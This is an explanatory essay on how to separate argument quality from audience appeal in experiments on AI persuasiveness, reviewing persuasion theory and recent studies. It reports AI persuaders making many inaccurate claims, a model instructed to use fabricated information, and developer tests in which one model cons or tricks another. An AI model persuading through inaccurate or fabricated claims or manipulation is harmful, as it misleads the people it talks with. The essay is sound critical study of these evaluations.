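# Separating argument quality from audience appeal in tests of AI persuasiveness

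## What a persuasion score mixes together

To study how messages change what people think and do, researchers usually give a message to some people and not others, then compare the two groups. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines persuasion as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication, where an attitude is a general evaluation of a person, object or issue. This deliberately broad definition covers both a voter whose attitude changes after reading a budget analysis and one whose attitude changes because they like the campaign song.

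Researchers now run such experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more than expert humans did. The main figure in these experiments is the persuasion effect, the average change in belief, attitude or behaviour that a message or conversation causes, compared with a control group.

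Suppose 1,000 people rate a city's plan to charge cars for entering the centre, on a scale from 0 to 100. Before rating it, a randomly chosen half talk with a model that argues for the charge, and the other half talk with the same model about cooking. If the first group averages 58 and the second 51, the persuasion effect is 7 points. We can say the conversation caused this difference because random assignment leaves no other systematic difference between the groups. But the 7 points are the combined effect of everything in the conversation.

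### Five ways to gain seven points

Say the model's main argument is that the charge will make the buses a quarter faster, because a similar charge did so in another city.

Argument strength is how much the reasons given raise the probability of the claim they support. The other city's experience is decent evidence if its roads and bus network are similar, but much weaker evidence if it also bought two hundred new buses that year.

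Argument valence is how desirable the audience finds the consequence that an argument cites. For example, a daily bus passenger wants faster buses, while someone who works from home doesn't care, even though both have seen the same evidence. Areni and Lutz (1988) distinguished argument valence from argument strength in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, and argued that earlier experiments had confounded the two.

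Conclusion desirability is how much the audience wants the conclusion to be true or adopted, regardless of the reasons given for it. A resident who hates traffic noise would support the charge whatever the argument for it, or with no argument at all. Desirability is easy to confuse with valence, but only valence depends on which argument the model makes. If the model argues for cleaner air instead of faster buses, the valence may change a great deal, while the resident wants the charge as much as before.

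A persuasion score also reflects how well the message fits the audience's prior beliefs. O'Keefe points out in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* that people tend to have favourable thoughts about a position they already lean towards and unfavourable thoughts about one they lean against, even when they are thinking hard.

The remaining component is style, which includes tone, confidence, length and vividness. Its effects can be mistaken for those of substance for years. *The Perceived And Actual Persuasiveness Of Different Types Of Inductive Arguments* (Hoeken, 1998) recounts one such case. Of 19 experiments that compared a single example with statistical evidence, 13 found the example more convincing and only 2 found the statistics more convincing. The examples were anecdotes, which are easier to picture than percentages, so these results don't prove that people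 prefer worse evidence. When Baesler and Burgoon varied vividness separately in 1994, the statistics were more persuasive.

Audience appeal is everything apart from argument strength that makes a message welcome to a given audience. It includes the message's valence, its style, how desirable its conclusion is, and how well it fits the audience's prior beliefs.

Perceived argument strength is the audience's own rating of how good or convincing an argument is, and it can differ from the argument's quality or from its effect. Hoeken gave 324 people a fictitious newspaper article in which a Dutch mayor claims that a new cultural centre will make a profit within four years. One version cited a single centre in a much larger university city, another cited a study of 27 centres in towns of varying size, and the third gave causes, such as a popular cinema nearby having burnt down. Readers rated the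 causal argument as stronger than the single example, but it made them no more inclined to accept the mayor's claim than the example did. The study of 27 centres produced the most acceptance, although readers rated it no stronger than the causal argument.

### Probability times value

An old model of attitudes shows how strength and valence can end up in the same number. The expectancy-value account, which goes back to the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, treats an attitude towards an action as the total of what a person expects from it. Schulze (2003) gives the formula, which written out is:

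attitude ∝ b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

Each b is the strength of the person's belief that the action has some consequence, which you can read as a probability. Each e is how positively or negatively the person evaluates that consequence. The sum includes only salient beliefs, the handful that come to mind. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the total has no natural unit and is meaningful only in comparisons.

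On this account, an argument for a policy contributes to a reader's attitude the probability of the consequence multiplied by its value to the reader, on a scale from −10 to 10. If an argument gives faster buses a probability of 0.3 and the reader values them at 9, it contributes 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. If another argument gives a modest benefit a probability of 0.9 and a second reader values it at 3, it also contributes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the two readers' other beliefs are alike, their attitudes move by the same amount, and a researcher who sees only the attitudes cannot tell whether the model's argument offered an unlikely benefit that the reader values highly or a likely one that the reader values less.

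Another, easier way to reach the same score is to list several unlikely, modest benefits. Three benefits, each with a probability of 0.3 and a value of 3, contribute 0.9 apiece and 2.7 together. Whether this works on real people depends on whether they add these contributions or average them, since the average is still 0.9. *Multiattribute measurement models and multiattribute attitude theory* (1975) tested the multiplying and adding experimentally and found reasonably high validity for Fishbein's theory. It also found that individuals combine attributes by different rules, and it raised but did not settle the question of whether they average. The formula is therefore better for identifying what can go wrong than for calculating an individual's attitude.

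A persuasion effect is a change from the reader's starting point, so the figure of 2.7 assumes that the reader had not thought of the consequence before. A reader who already gave faster buses a probability of 0.2, and now gives them 0.3, moves by only 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

The second matters more. The formula uses the reader's own probability estimate, so if the evidence supports 0.3 and a confident paragraph leaves the reader at 0.9, the formula uses 0.9. Argument strength depends on what the reasons warrant, but a contribution of 2.7 can come either from good evidence for a modest benefit or from a reader overestimating the probability of the same benefit.

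### Practical and factual conclusions

It would be a mistake to conclude that valence is always a contaminant. That depends on what the model is arguing for.

"The city should introduce the charge" is a practical conclusion because it recommends an action. Walton's *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences* gives the standard form of argument for such conclusions: if doing A will plausibly have good consequences, then A should be done. He illustrates the negative version with a doctor who tells a patient to eat less salt because salt raises blood pressure and high blood pressure is bad for the patient. The advice would have no point if high blood pressure weren't bad, yet nobody would accuse the doctor of appealing to what the patient wants. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) uses a version that states the value as a separate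 premise: A leads to B, B is desirable, therefore A is desirable.

Walton says a critic should ask three questions about any argument of this form: how probable the consequences are, what evidence supports them, and whether there are consequences of the opposite value. The first two test the argument's strength, and the third checks for consequences it left out.

"The charge in the other city made its buses faster" is a factual conclusion, so how much anyone would like it to be true is no evidence for it. ICAR's *Ad consequentiam*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, illustrates the mistake of treating desirability as evidence with the argument that God must exist because otherwise many people are praying for nothing. Fallacy Files, a reference site on bad arguments, likewise holds that consequences are reasonable to consider when judging a policy or plan but cannot by themselves settle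 whether a belief is true.

(Consequences in another sense can of course be evidence for a fact. ICAR's example is an investigator who notices that a friend of the victim began spending large sums soon after a theft. The spending bears on who did it because somebody observed it. Nobody had to want it.)

Every practical argument of this kind contains a factual claim. "We should introduce the charge because it will speed up the buses" depends on whether the charge *will* speed up the buses, and how much the reader wants faster buses should not affect her answer to that question. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.3, but a passenger who values fast buses at 9 wants them so much that she estimates the probability at 0.6. The argument then contributes 5.4 instead of 2.7. An attitude score therefore counts her wish twice, properly as the value of the outcome and improperly as evidence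 that the outcome will happen.

So what counts as contamination in a persuasion test differs by the kind of conclusion:

| What moved the reader | "We should do X" | "X is true" |
|---|---|---|
| Argument strength | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Argument valence | Legitimate as the value of the outcome; contamination where it inflates the probability | Contamination |
| Conclusion desirability | Contamination where it makes the reader go easy on the reasons | Contamination |
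| Fit with prior beliefs | Legitimate where those beliefs rest on evidence; contamination where they excuse bad reasons | The same |
| Style | Contamination, except where it only makes the reasons easier to follow | The same |

The control group corrects for part of this. Residents who hate traffic noise are in both groups, so their existing support for the charge cancels out of the 7 points. But any extra readiness to be convinced still counts toward the 7 points, because only the people who heard the argument had a chance to show it.

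The table also shows why the wording of the outcome question matters. Answers to "Do you support the charge?" reflect every legitimate and illegitimate influence in the middle column. "How likely is it that the charge will make the buses a quarter faster?" concerns only the factual claim. Hoeken asked his readers how probable it was that the centre would make a profit within four years, rather than whether the town should build it. Wishful thinking can still distort answers to such a question, but valuing the outcome is no longer a legitimate reason for a reader to score higher.

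### Does attention solve the problem?

Petty and Cacioppo's Elaboration Likelihood Model, for decades a standard theory of persuasion, describes two routes by which people are persuaded. People with the motivation and ability to think carefully about the information that bears on an issue, which the model calls "elaboration", take the central route, and the quality of the arguments largely decides whether they change their minds. People who lack either take the peripheral route and rely on surface cues, such as an expert's name or an attractive face. The two routes are the ends of a continuum. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann tested the idea in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983) by showing 160 undergraduates a magazine advertisement for a fictitious disposable razor. Some had a reason to care because they expected to choose a razor to take home afterwards. The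 quality of the arguments made more difference to these students than to the rest, and the fame of the endorsers made less.

Thinking hard about a message can reduce the influence of a celebrity endorsement. It does much less to reduce the influence of other forms of appeal, because a person can think hard and still be biased. Petty and Cacioppo contrast a couple choosing a mortgage, who want the best loan and do not mind which bank it comes from, with parents deciding whether their children are delinquents. The parents may well think harder than the couple, but they would much rather reach one answer than the other.

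The model also uses "argument" differently from the way a logician would. Petty and Cacioppo count as an argument any information that lets a person judge something on the dimensions that matter to that person. In their example of a cigarette advertisement with riders in majestic mountains, the scenery can be an argument to teenage smokers, who care about the brand's image, and a mere surface cue to non-smokers over fifty. This definition is reasonable for explaining why people change their minds, but an evaluator can't use it to determine whether they should have.

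An evaluator needs a normative standard for that, meaning a rule for judging arguments that does not depend on whether the audience was convinced. The most familiar one is soundness, which requires that an argument's premises be true and adequately support its conclusion. Soundness therefore requires more than argument strength. If the model invented the other city's bus figures, its argument might look strong to anyone who believed them, but it would be unsound.

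When a question has a known answer, researchers can measure a persuader's truth advantage, which is how much more successful it is when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. A model that moves people 9 points towards true answers and 6 points towards false ones has a truth advantage of 3 points, so most of its persuasive effect does not depend on the claim being true.

An experimenter who instead varies the arguments directly needs a manipulation check, a measurement of whether the experiment changed only the feature it was meant to change. For the bus argument, the experimenter could write one version with good evidence and one with poor evidence, have independent judges rate how well each supports the claim, and ask readers of each version how much they would like faster buses. The manipulation worked as intended if the judges rate the version with good evidence higher and both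 groups of readers want faster buses about equally. If readers of the version with good evidence also want faster buses more, the experiment has changed the valence as well as the strength, and either could explain a difference in persuasion.

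## What the main tests of AI persuasiveness record

In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked people how much they agreed with a claim, gave them a short written argument for it, and asked again. Their report, *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models*, scored each argument by the average change in agreement. Arguments written by Anthropic's best model at the time were about as persuasive as those written by people.

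Most of the large tests since then have used conversations, because that is how people use chatbots. Researchers disagree about whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages customised to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a large benefit from interaction in a much bigger set of experiments. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%. But a nine-minute conversation also contains more words and claims than a 200-word message and takes more of the reader's attention, and any of these could explain the difference.

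### Counting the facts

The 2025 experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person in the main treatment groups discussed a political issue with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with the position the model argued for, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The researchers randomised which model the person got, whether it had extra training in persuasion, whether it had information about the person, and which of eight instructions it received. The most basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or provide lots of facts and evidence.

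The instruction to provide facts worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. The instruction to appeal to moral values did worse than the plain one. Personal information about the user added less than half a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues then had GPT-4o pick out the fact-checkable claims in 91,000 conversations, and had a version of the model with web search rate each claim's accuracy. Professional fact-checkers checked 198 messages, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84. Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the direction of the relationship is much clearer than its strength.

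When told to provide facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Otherwise it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. People therefore heard roughly 16 accurate and 9 inaccurate claims under the facts instruction, compared with at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones under the others. We can't tell from the attitude score which kind changed anyone's mind, so we can't conclude that people respond to evidence.

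The researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than when it had the ordinary instruction to use facts. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making so many claims. Science News went further in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, reporting that AIs are equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the result is very weak evidence about how persuasive a conversation full of fabrications would be.

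Across all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. When they trained small and large open models on conversations that had persuaded people, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points while persuasion hardly changed. Within the range these experiments covered, persuasion seems to have depended heavily on the number of claims and very little on their accuracy.

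### Bots that had to avoid facts

Another way to find out what facts contribute is to remove them. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) did this around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, after a first experiment before the 2024 US presidential election.

In the American experiment, 2,306 people chatted with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the bot was told to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to the person's political preferences, all at once. Afterwards the two groups differed by 2.9 points on a 0-to-100 scale of candidate preference. This figure is the difference between the effects of two opposing bots, whereas the scores in the UK experiments compare a bot with no persuasion. If the two American bots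 were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points.

In Canada and Poland, the researchers randomly assigned some bots to argue without facts or evidence:

| | Gap between opposing bots, usual instructions | Gap between opposing bots, no facts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.0 points | 4.2 points | 59% |
| Poland | 9.9 points | 2.2 points | 78% |

The Polish experiment also included bots that didn't personalise their arguments. Removing personalisation reduced the gap by only 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

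This is better evidence for the importance of facts than a correlation, because the researchers assigned the instruction at random. However, the instruction changed more than the evidence. A bot that can't say "a similar charge made another city's buses a quarter faster" has to say something else, perhaps that everyone would enjoy a shorter wait at the bus stop. The second version offers weaker support, but it is also vaguer and sounds less expert. To separate these differences, the experiments would have needed a third bot that gave just as many specific facts, all irrelevant to the conclusion, and neither had one.

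The size of the effect also depended heavily on the topic. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, 193 people without extreme views talked with a bot arguing for or against the measure. The gap was 22.7 points, about eight times the gap between the Harris and Trump bots. Better reasoning is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Most Americans had already heard a great deal about Harris and Trump, and had far less reason to have settled views on psychedelics. Comparing one model's score on an obscure issue with another's on a famous one is therefore a very poor way to judge either model's arguments.

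### An AI at human speed

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people expected to be good at persuasion. Across 18,978 conversations, they randomly matched 6,923 people with an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about something non-political. They didn't tell anyone whether their partner was human. In the first three studies, they measured agreement with one of ten UK policies and instructed the AI to use facts, the instruction that had worked best in 2025.

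| Human persuaders | Persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |

The AI's average effect in the first two studies was 13.9 points. This was higher than any individual human's estimated effect, even though the debaters had chosen the policies and had eight hours of paid preparation.

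Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. In the most informative part of the study, the researchers removed these advantages by making some of the AIs write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. These AIs did about as well as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

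When the AI had roughly the same space and time as a debater, it did no better than a debater. This is strong evidence against the idea that the AI won because it had better arguments available. It may still have had better arguments that needed more room, but nothing in the experiment shows this.

The researchers think the AI wins because it delivers more information. The handicap cut its fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. If people gave weight only to the true claims, leaving the false ones out of the count should have improved the prediction, and it did the reverse. (Thirteen averages are not many, and the groups differed in plenty of other ways.)

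The handicap also changed several things at once. Shorter messages contain fewer claims and are easier to answer, and a wait of a minute and a half gives the reader time to think of objections. The 2025 figure of 0.3 points per claim doesn't fit these conversations either. At that rate, losing 25 claims would have reduced the effect by 7.5 points, but the handicap reduced it by 4.2. The later claims in a long list probably add less than the first few, or else the other effects of the handicap partly made up for the loss.

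People who talked with the handicapped AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker, said they had learned about 12 points less, and felt about 7 points less understood. The researchers see this as a sign that the handicap mainly reduced information. But these ratings measure perceived argument strength, and feeling informed is poor evidence of being informed. Elsewhere in the same data, inaccurate claims were associated with a feeling of having learned a lot just as strongly as accurate ones were. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was also almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

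### Pennies for Save the Children

The fourth study measured behaviour. People talked with either an AI, a professional canvasser or a non-political chatbot, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

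Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI increased both the share of people who gave anything and the amount donors gave.

Measuring real donations rules out some explanations that an attitude scale leaves open, since participants would have to spend money to please the researcher. But it doesn't separate argument strength from appeal. Someone might donate because the AI gave good evidence that the money helps, because she cares about children and the AI reminded her of them, or because it asked her to commit to an amount. The first two are proper parts of an argument for donating, since "you should give" is a conclusion about what to do. But someone who gives 50 pence because of a false belief about what it buys also adds 50 pence to the score.

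The researchers tried to find the cause by asking people to rate their partner on 14 statements covering seven possible mechanisms, such as emotion, regret and information about impact. The AI scored higher on all 14. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. People who have just given money away tend to look kindly on whatever persuaded them, so it is hard to tell from a questionnaire they fill in afterwards which feature was responsible.

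Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, and that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. So a model that scores well on a 0–100 attitude scale won't necessarily get people to act.

### Do more facts mean better arguments?

Both groups of researchers found that fact-filled messages persuade more. Concluding from this that good arguments persuade more requires several assumptions that the experiments don't support.

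A good argument needs true facts, and many of the claims in these tests were inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments, the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness contained 22 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with about 6 claims and 16% across all conversations. The Nature study had a related problem. Nature Asia (2025) quotes Vargiu and Nai's worry that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

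Another assumption is that the facts support the conclusion. The fact-checking in these studies rated the accuracy of each claim separately, but an accurate claim can be irrelevant to the conclusion. In the congestion-charge example, a model could report that the other city's buses became a quarter faster, leave out the two hundred new buses, and be rated fully accurate even though its argument was weak. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, said in a press statement republished by The Good Men Project that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

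Finally, the number of facts might matter for reasons unrelated to what they prove. If a model gives a resident thirty facts about the congestion charge, for example, they might persuade her partly because there are so many. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more, and say that their data don't distinguish between them.

- Each fact might raise her estimate that the charge will work by a little. If the facts are true and relevant, this is argument strength.
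- One of the thirty might happen to be about asthma, and her son has asthma. She is then responding to valence, and the other twenty-nine facts were wasted on her.
- She might think that anyone who knows thirty facts about congestion charging is probably right about it. This is a surface cue, like a celebrity's face on a razor advertisement.

Any of these would produce the same correlation between claims and persuasion and make the no-facts bots less effective. I think the results suggest that people respond to what looks like evidence, but the tests so far haven't shown that they respond to how good it is.

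### Arguing back

The causes discussed so far are all features of the message, but there is some evidence that people also behave differently when they believe they are talking to a machine.

Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was a human participant. A language model wrote the replies in both cases, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the person's view. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see no point in trying to change a chatbot's mind, because they think its opinions are fixed or that it doesn't really have any.

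This matters for argument quality because objections do more damage to weak arguments than to strong ones. If nobody asks whether the other city also bought new buses, the bus argument persuades about as well as one based on a careful comparison of twenty cities. So an AI that people don't argue with could gain the most persuasiveness when its arguments are weakest. That is a prediction, though, and Tomaino doesn't say in his account whether he varied the quality of the arguments. It's also hard to be sure that arguing less caused the extra persuasion, since people who already find a reply convincing have less to argue about.

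The effect would influence some tests more than others. People in the Nature study knew that an AI would try to persuade them, so their scores may include some of the effect. People in the 2026 experiments were not told, but they could have guessed, since 294 words appearing in under a second is a fairly strong sign of an AI.

People's beliefs about an AI can also reduce its influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions, using the same instructions for everyone. It persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. A model's score can therefore change even when its instructions and the position it argues for stay the same.

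### What developers score

AI companies publish some of their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-4.5, from February 2025, reported two games. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist who tries to get another model to donate money. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to trick another into saying a code word. The scores record how often the trick succeeds and, in MakeMePay, how much money is donated.

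These two tests are sensible if you are worried about fraud, but neither score could measure argument quality. Both tests count success by any means, so a model that lies well will beat one that reasons well, and no human changes their mind in either.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also disagreed about how much the risk from AI persuasion matters. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its equivalent, the Frontier Safety Framework, focusing on models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

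*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, an outside evaluation by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures whether a model will *try* to persuade someone of something harmful. It argues that experiments on people are expensive and ethically difficult for such topics, and that simulated people don't reliably predict what real people would believe. Scoring attempts avoids both problems, but a clumsy attempt counts the same as a brilliant one. The result therefore measures the model's willingness to persuade and doesn't show why anyone would be convinced.

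### Outside the paid survey

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it, and that laboratory studies skip this step by paying people to talk to a chatbot. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is smaller than you might expect from replacing a canvasser with software.

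Hackenburg and his colleagues largely accept this. They write in their 2025 paper that the long, information-dense conversations that work best may also be the hardest to get people to have. Their one piece of evidence to the contrary is that participants stayed for seven exchanges on average, though they could leave after two and still be paid. But these people had signed up to do paid surveys and may be unusually patient with surveys.

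AI could also influence people without having to win their attention, because they already ask it for advice. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations based on questions from the discussion site Reddit and used a model to label the persuasive techniques in the replies. When the AI models had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63% of popular human replies to the same questions. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human ones.

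I wouldn't read too much into this. A label that applies to practically every reply probably covers a lot of ordinary explanation. For example, mentioning how many Americans have had a depressive episode counts as a technique, even when it's meant to reassure someone. A "logical appeal" can also be illogical, since the label describes the kind of argument and not whether the reasoning is sound. And because another model played the user, no person's beliefs could change. The audit shows that the style that does well in persuasion experiments is also common in everyday answers, but not whether it persuades people there.

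In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations, to see how long the effects had lasted. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

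The paper argues that an effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come from people telling researchers what they want to hear, and this seems right for the part that lasted. It adds that attitudes formed without much thought tend to fade faster, yet the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did (14% against 5%). This is some evidence against the idea that the AI just overwhelmed people with text. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the arguments, because someone can think carefully about a false claim, believe it, and remember it for ten months.

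## Why pretested "strong" and "weak" arguments do not isolate quality

An experimenter could test what good reasoning contributes to persuasion by giving some people good arguments and others bad arguments for the same position, then comparing the two groups. Psychologists have run experiments like this since the late 1970s, often letting a pilot audience decide which arguments are good.

### The thought-listing pretest

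The usual procedure has four steps.

1. The researcher writes a pool of arguments for one position.
2. A pilot group reads them, with instructions to think carefully, and lists the thoughts that come to mind.
3. Independent coders, or the pilot participants themselves, sort the thoughts into favourable, unfavourable and neutral.
4. The researcher calls an argument strong if it produced mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it produced mostly unfavourable ones, then builds a message from each kind for the main experiment.

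*Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*, an experiment about a shower foam, turns such a list into a score by subtracting the number of unfavourable thoughts from the number of favourable ones and dividing by the total number of thoughts. Someone who lists six favourable, two unfavourable and two neutral thoughts scores (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4.

The sorting does not depend on why a thought is favourable. "That study had a proper comparison group" and "I could use a higher salary" each count as one favourable thought, so an argument can qualify as strong by producing either kind.

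Many of these experiments use the same materials, which argue that American universities should introduce a senior comprehensive exam, a test that students would have to pass in their main subject to graduate. There are nine strong arguments and nine weak or very weak ones, all supposedly in favour of the exam. One strong argument cites a five-year study in which average grades at Duke University rose by 31% after the exam was introduced, compared with 8% at similar universities without one. Another is that graduates would earn higher starting salaries. In the weak arguments, the exam's consequences include more parental support and more anxiety among students.

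Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording with either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. They told half the students that the exam might start the following year, and the other half that it might start in ten years, when it could no longer affect them. They also attributed the recording either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a high-school class. Averaged over those two sources, attitudes towards the exam, in standard deviations, were:

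| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam might start next year | 0.63 | −0.48 | 1.11 |
| Exam might start in ten years | 0.14 | −0.20 | 0.34 |

The choice of arguments had a much larger effect on students who might have to take the exam, as the Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts for people with a reason to think about the arguments. It's less clear what those students were responding to. The two messages were equally long, and a pretest found them equally easy to follow, but Petty and colleagues describe no similar check on how much students would welcome the consequences each message described.

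The arguments also changed what students thought of the speaker. Those who heard the strong arguments rated his qualifications 2.7 points higher on an 11-point scale than those who heard the weak ones. The experiment was designed to change his apparent expertise by attributing the report to either the commission or the high-school class, but choosing the commission raised the same rating by only 1.1 points. It's reasonable to think better of someone who argues well, but students who heard the better arguments were therefore also listening to a speaker they considered more qualified.

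### O'Keefe's objection

A strong argument is by definition one that attentive people respond well to. So if an experiment like this found that both messages persuaded attentive people equally, a researcher could always defend the theory that good arguments persuade attentive people by replying that the arguments can't really have been strong and weak. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* quotes the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe, who compared the finding that strong arguments persuade attentive people to the finding that bachelors are unmarried.

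The experiments are still useful despite this objection. The pretest sorts arguments by one group's thoughts, while the experiment measures another group's attitudes, and the definition doesn't guarantee that students will think harder about an exam they might have to take. Petty and colleagues could have found the same gap in both rows of the table, which would have counted against their theory. The circularity affects only the claim that people who think carefully are persuaded by good arguments, but that is the claim an evaluator of AI persuasion most wants to test.

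O'Keefe quotes Petty and Cacioppo's admission that they had "ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious". In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, they also write that attitudes can't be correct in any absolute sense, and suspect that people see an attitude as correct when it seems good for their physical or psychological well-being. On that view, a higher salary is a real merit of the exam, and mentioning it makes an argument better.

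O'Keefe thought the strong exam arguments were probably also better by an independent standard. But he objected that they differed from the weak ones in several ways at once, including how relevant the evidence was, whether the cited sources had something to gain, and how desirable the promised benefits were. The experiments can't show which of these differences persuaded people.

### What differed between the exam arguments

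Areni and Lutz tried to separate two of them by asking participants how probable and how desirable each consequence of the exam was. The strong and weak arguments differed in desirability but not in probability, so Areni and Lutz concluded that Petty and Cacioppo had varied only argument valence.

Under the expectancy-value formula, two arguments could differ widely in their effect on attitude because of valence alone. Suppose a student considers higher salaries and greater anxiety equally likely consequences, each with a probability of 0.6, and values them at 8 and −6. The salary argument contributes 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 to her attitude and the anxiety argument contributes 0.6 × −6 = −3.6, a difference of 8.4.

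*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* put the question to judges instead of an ordinary audience. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, broke all 18 arguments into claims and supporting reasons. They then used a published method that pairs each type of argument with critical questions. The Duke argument, for example, explains the rise in grades by students working harder and staff teaching better, so one question is whether anything else could plausibly explain it. The judges thought so, since students might have stopped wasting time on irrelevant subjects. (A 31% rise would also take an average of 3.0 to 3.9 on the usual American four-point scale, which is a little hard to believe.)

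The judges' answers could be favourable to the argument, unfavourable or neutral. Questions about whether the exam would cause the consequence counted as strength questions, and those about whether the consequence was desirable counted as valence questions.

| Share of all answers about the set | Strong set | Weak set |
|---|---|---|
| Strength questions, favourable | 54.83% | 35.31% |
| Strength questions, unfavourable | 2.99% | 14.58% |
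| Valence questions, favourable | 34.84% | 36.10% |
| Valence questions, unfavourable | 0% | 10.73% |

These percentages are shares of all the answers about a set, so strength and valence can't be compared directly. Excluding neutral answers, roughly 5% of the answers to strength questions were unfavourable for the strong set and 29% for the weak set. For valence questions, the figures were 0% and about 23%. The weak arguments were therefore worse on both strength and valence.

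This is only two people's judgement. The paper gives no figure for how often they agreed, and doesn't mention hiding from them which arguments Petty and Cacioppo had called weak. A judge who knows an argument is supposed to be weak may look harder for its flaws. Still, O'Keefe had reached a similar view by reading the messages himself.

### How both findings can be right

Areni and Lutz found no difference in strength, but the judges found a large one. The 2002 paper attributes this discrepancy to flaws that ordinary participants didn't notice. In its follow-up experiment, which varied strength while holding desirability constant, readers almost never mentioned the flaws, which supports this explanation.

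The two studies may also have measured different things. Areni and Lutz defined strength as the audience's estimate of how probable the consequence is, and a consequence can seem probable for reasons that have nothing to do with the argument. A formula that Areni, in *The Proposition-Probability Model of Argument Structure and Message Acceptance*, later used to describe arguments makes this easier to see:

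p(claim) = p(claim | data) × p(data) + p(claim | not data) × p(not data)

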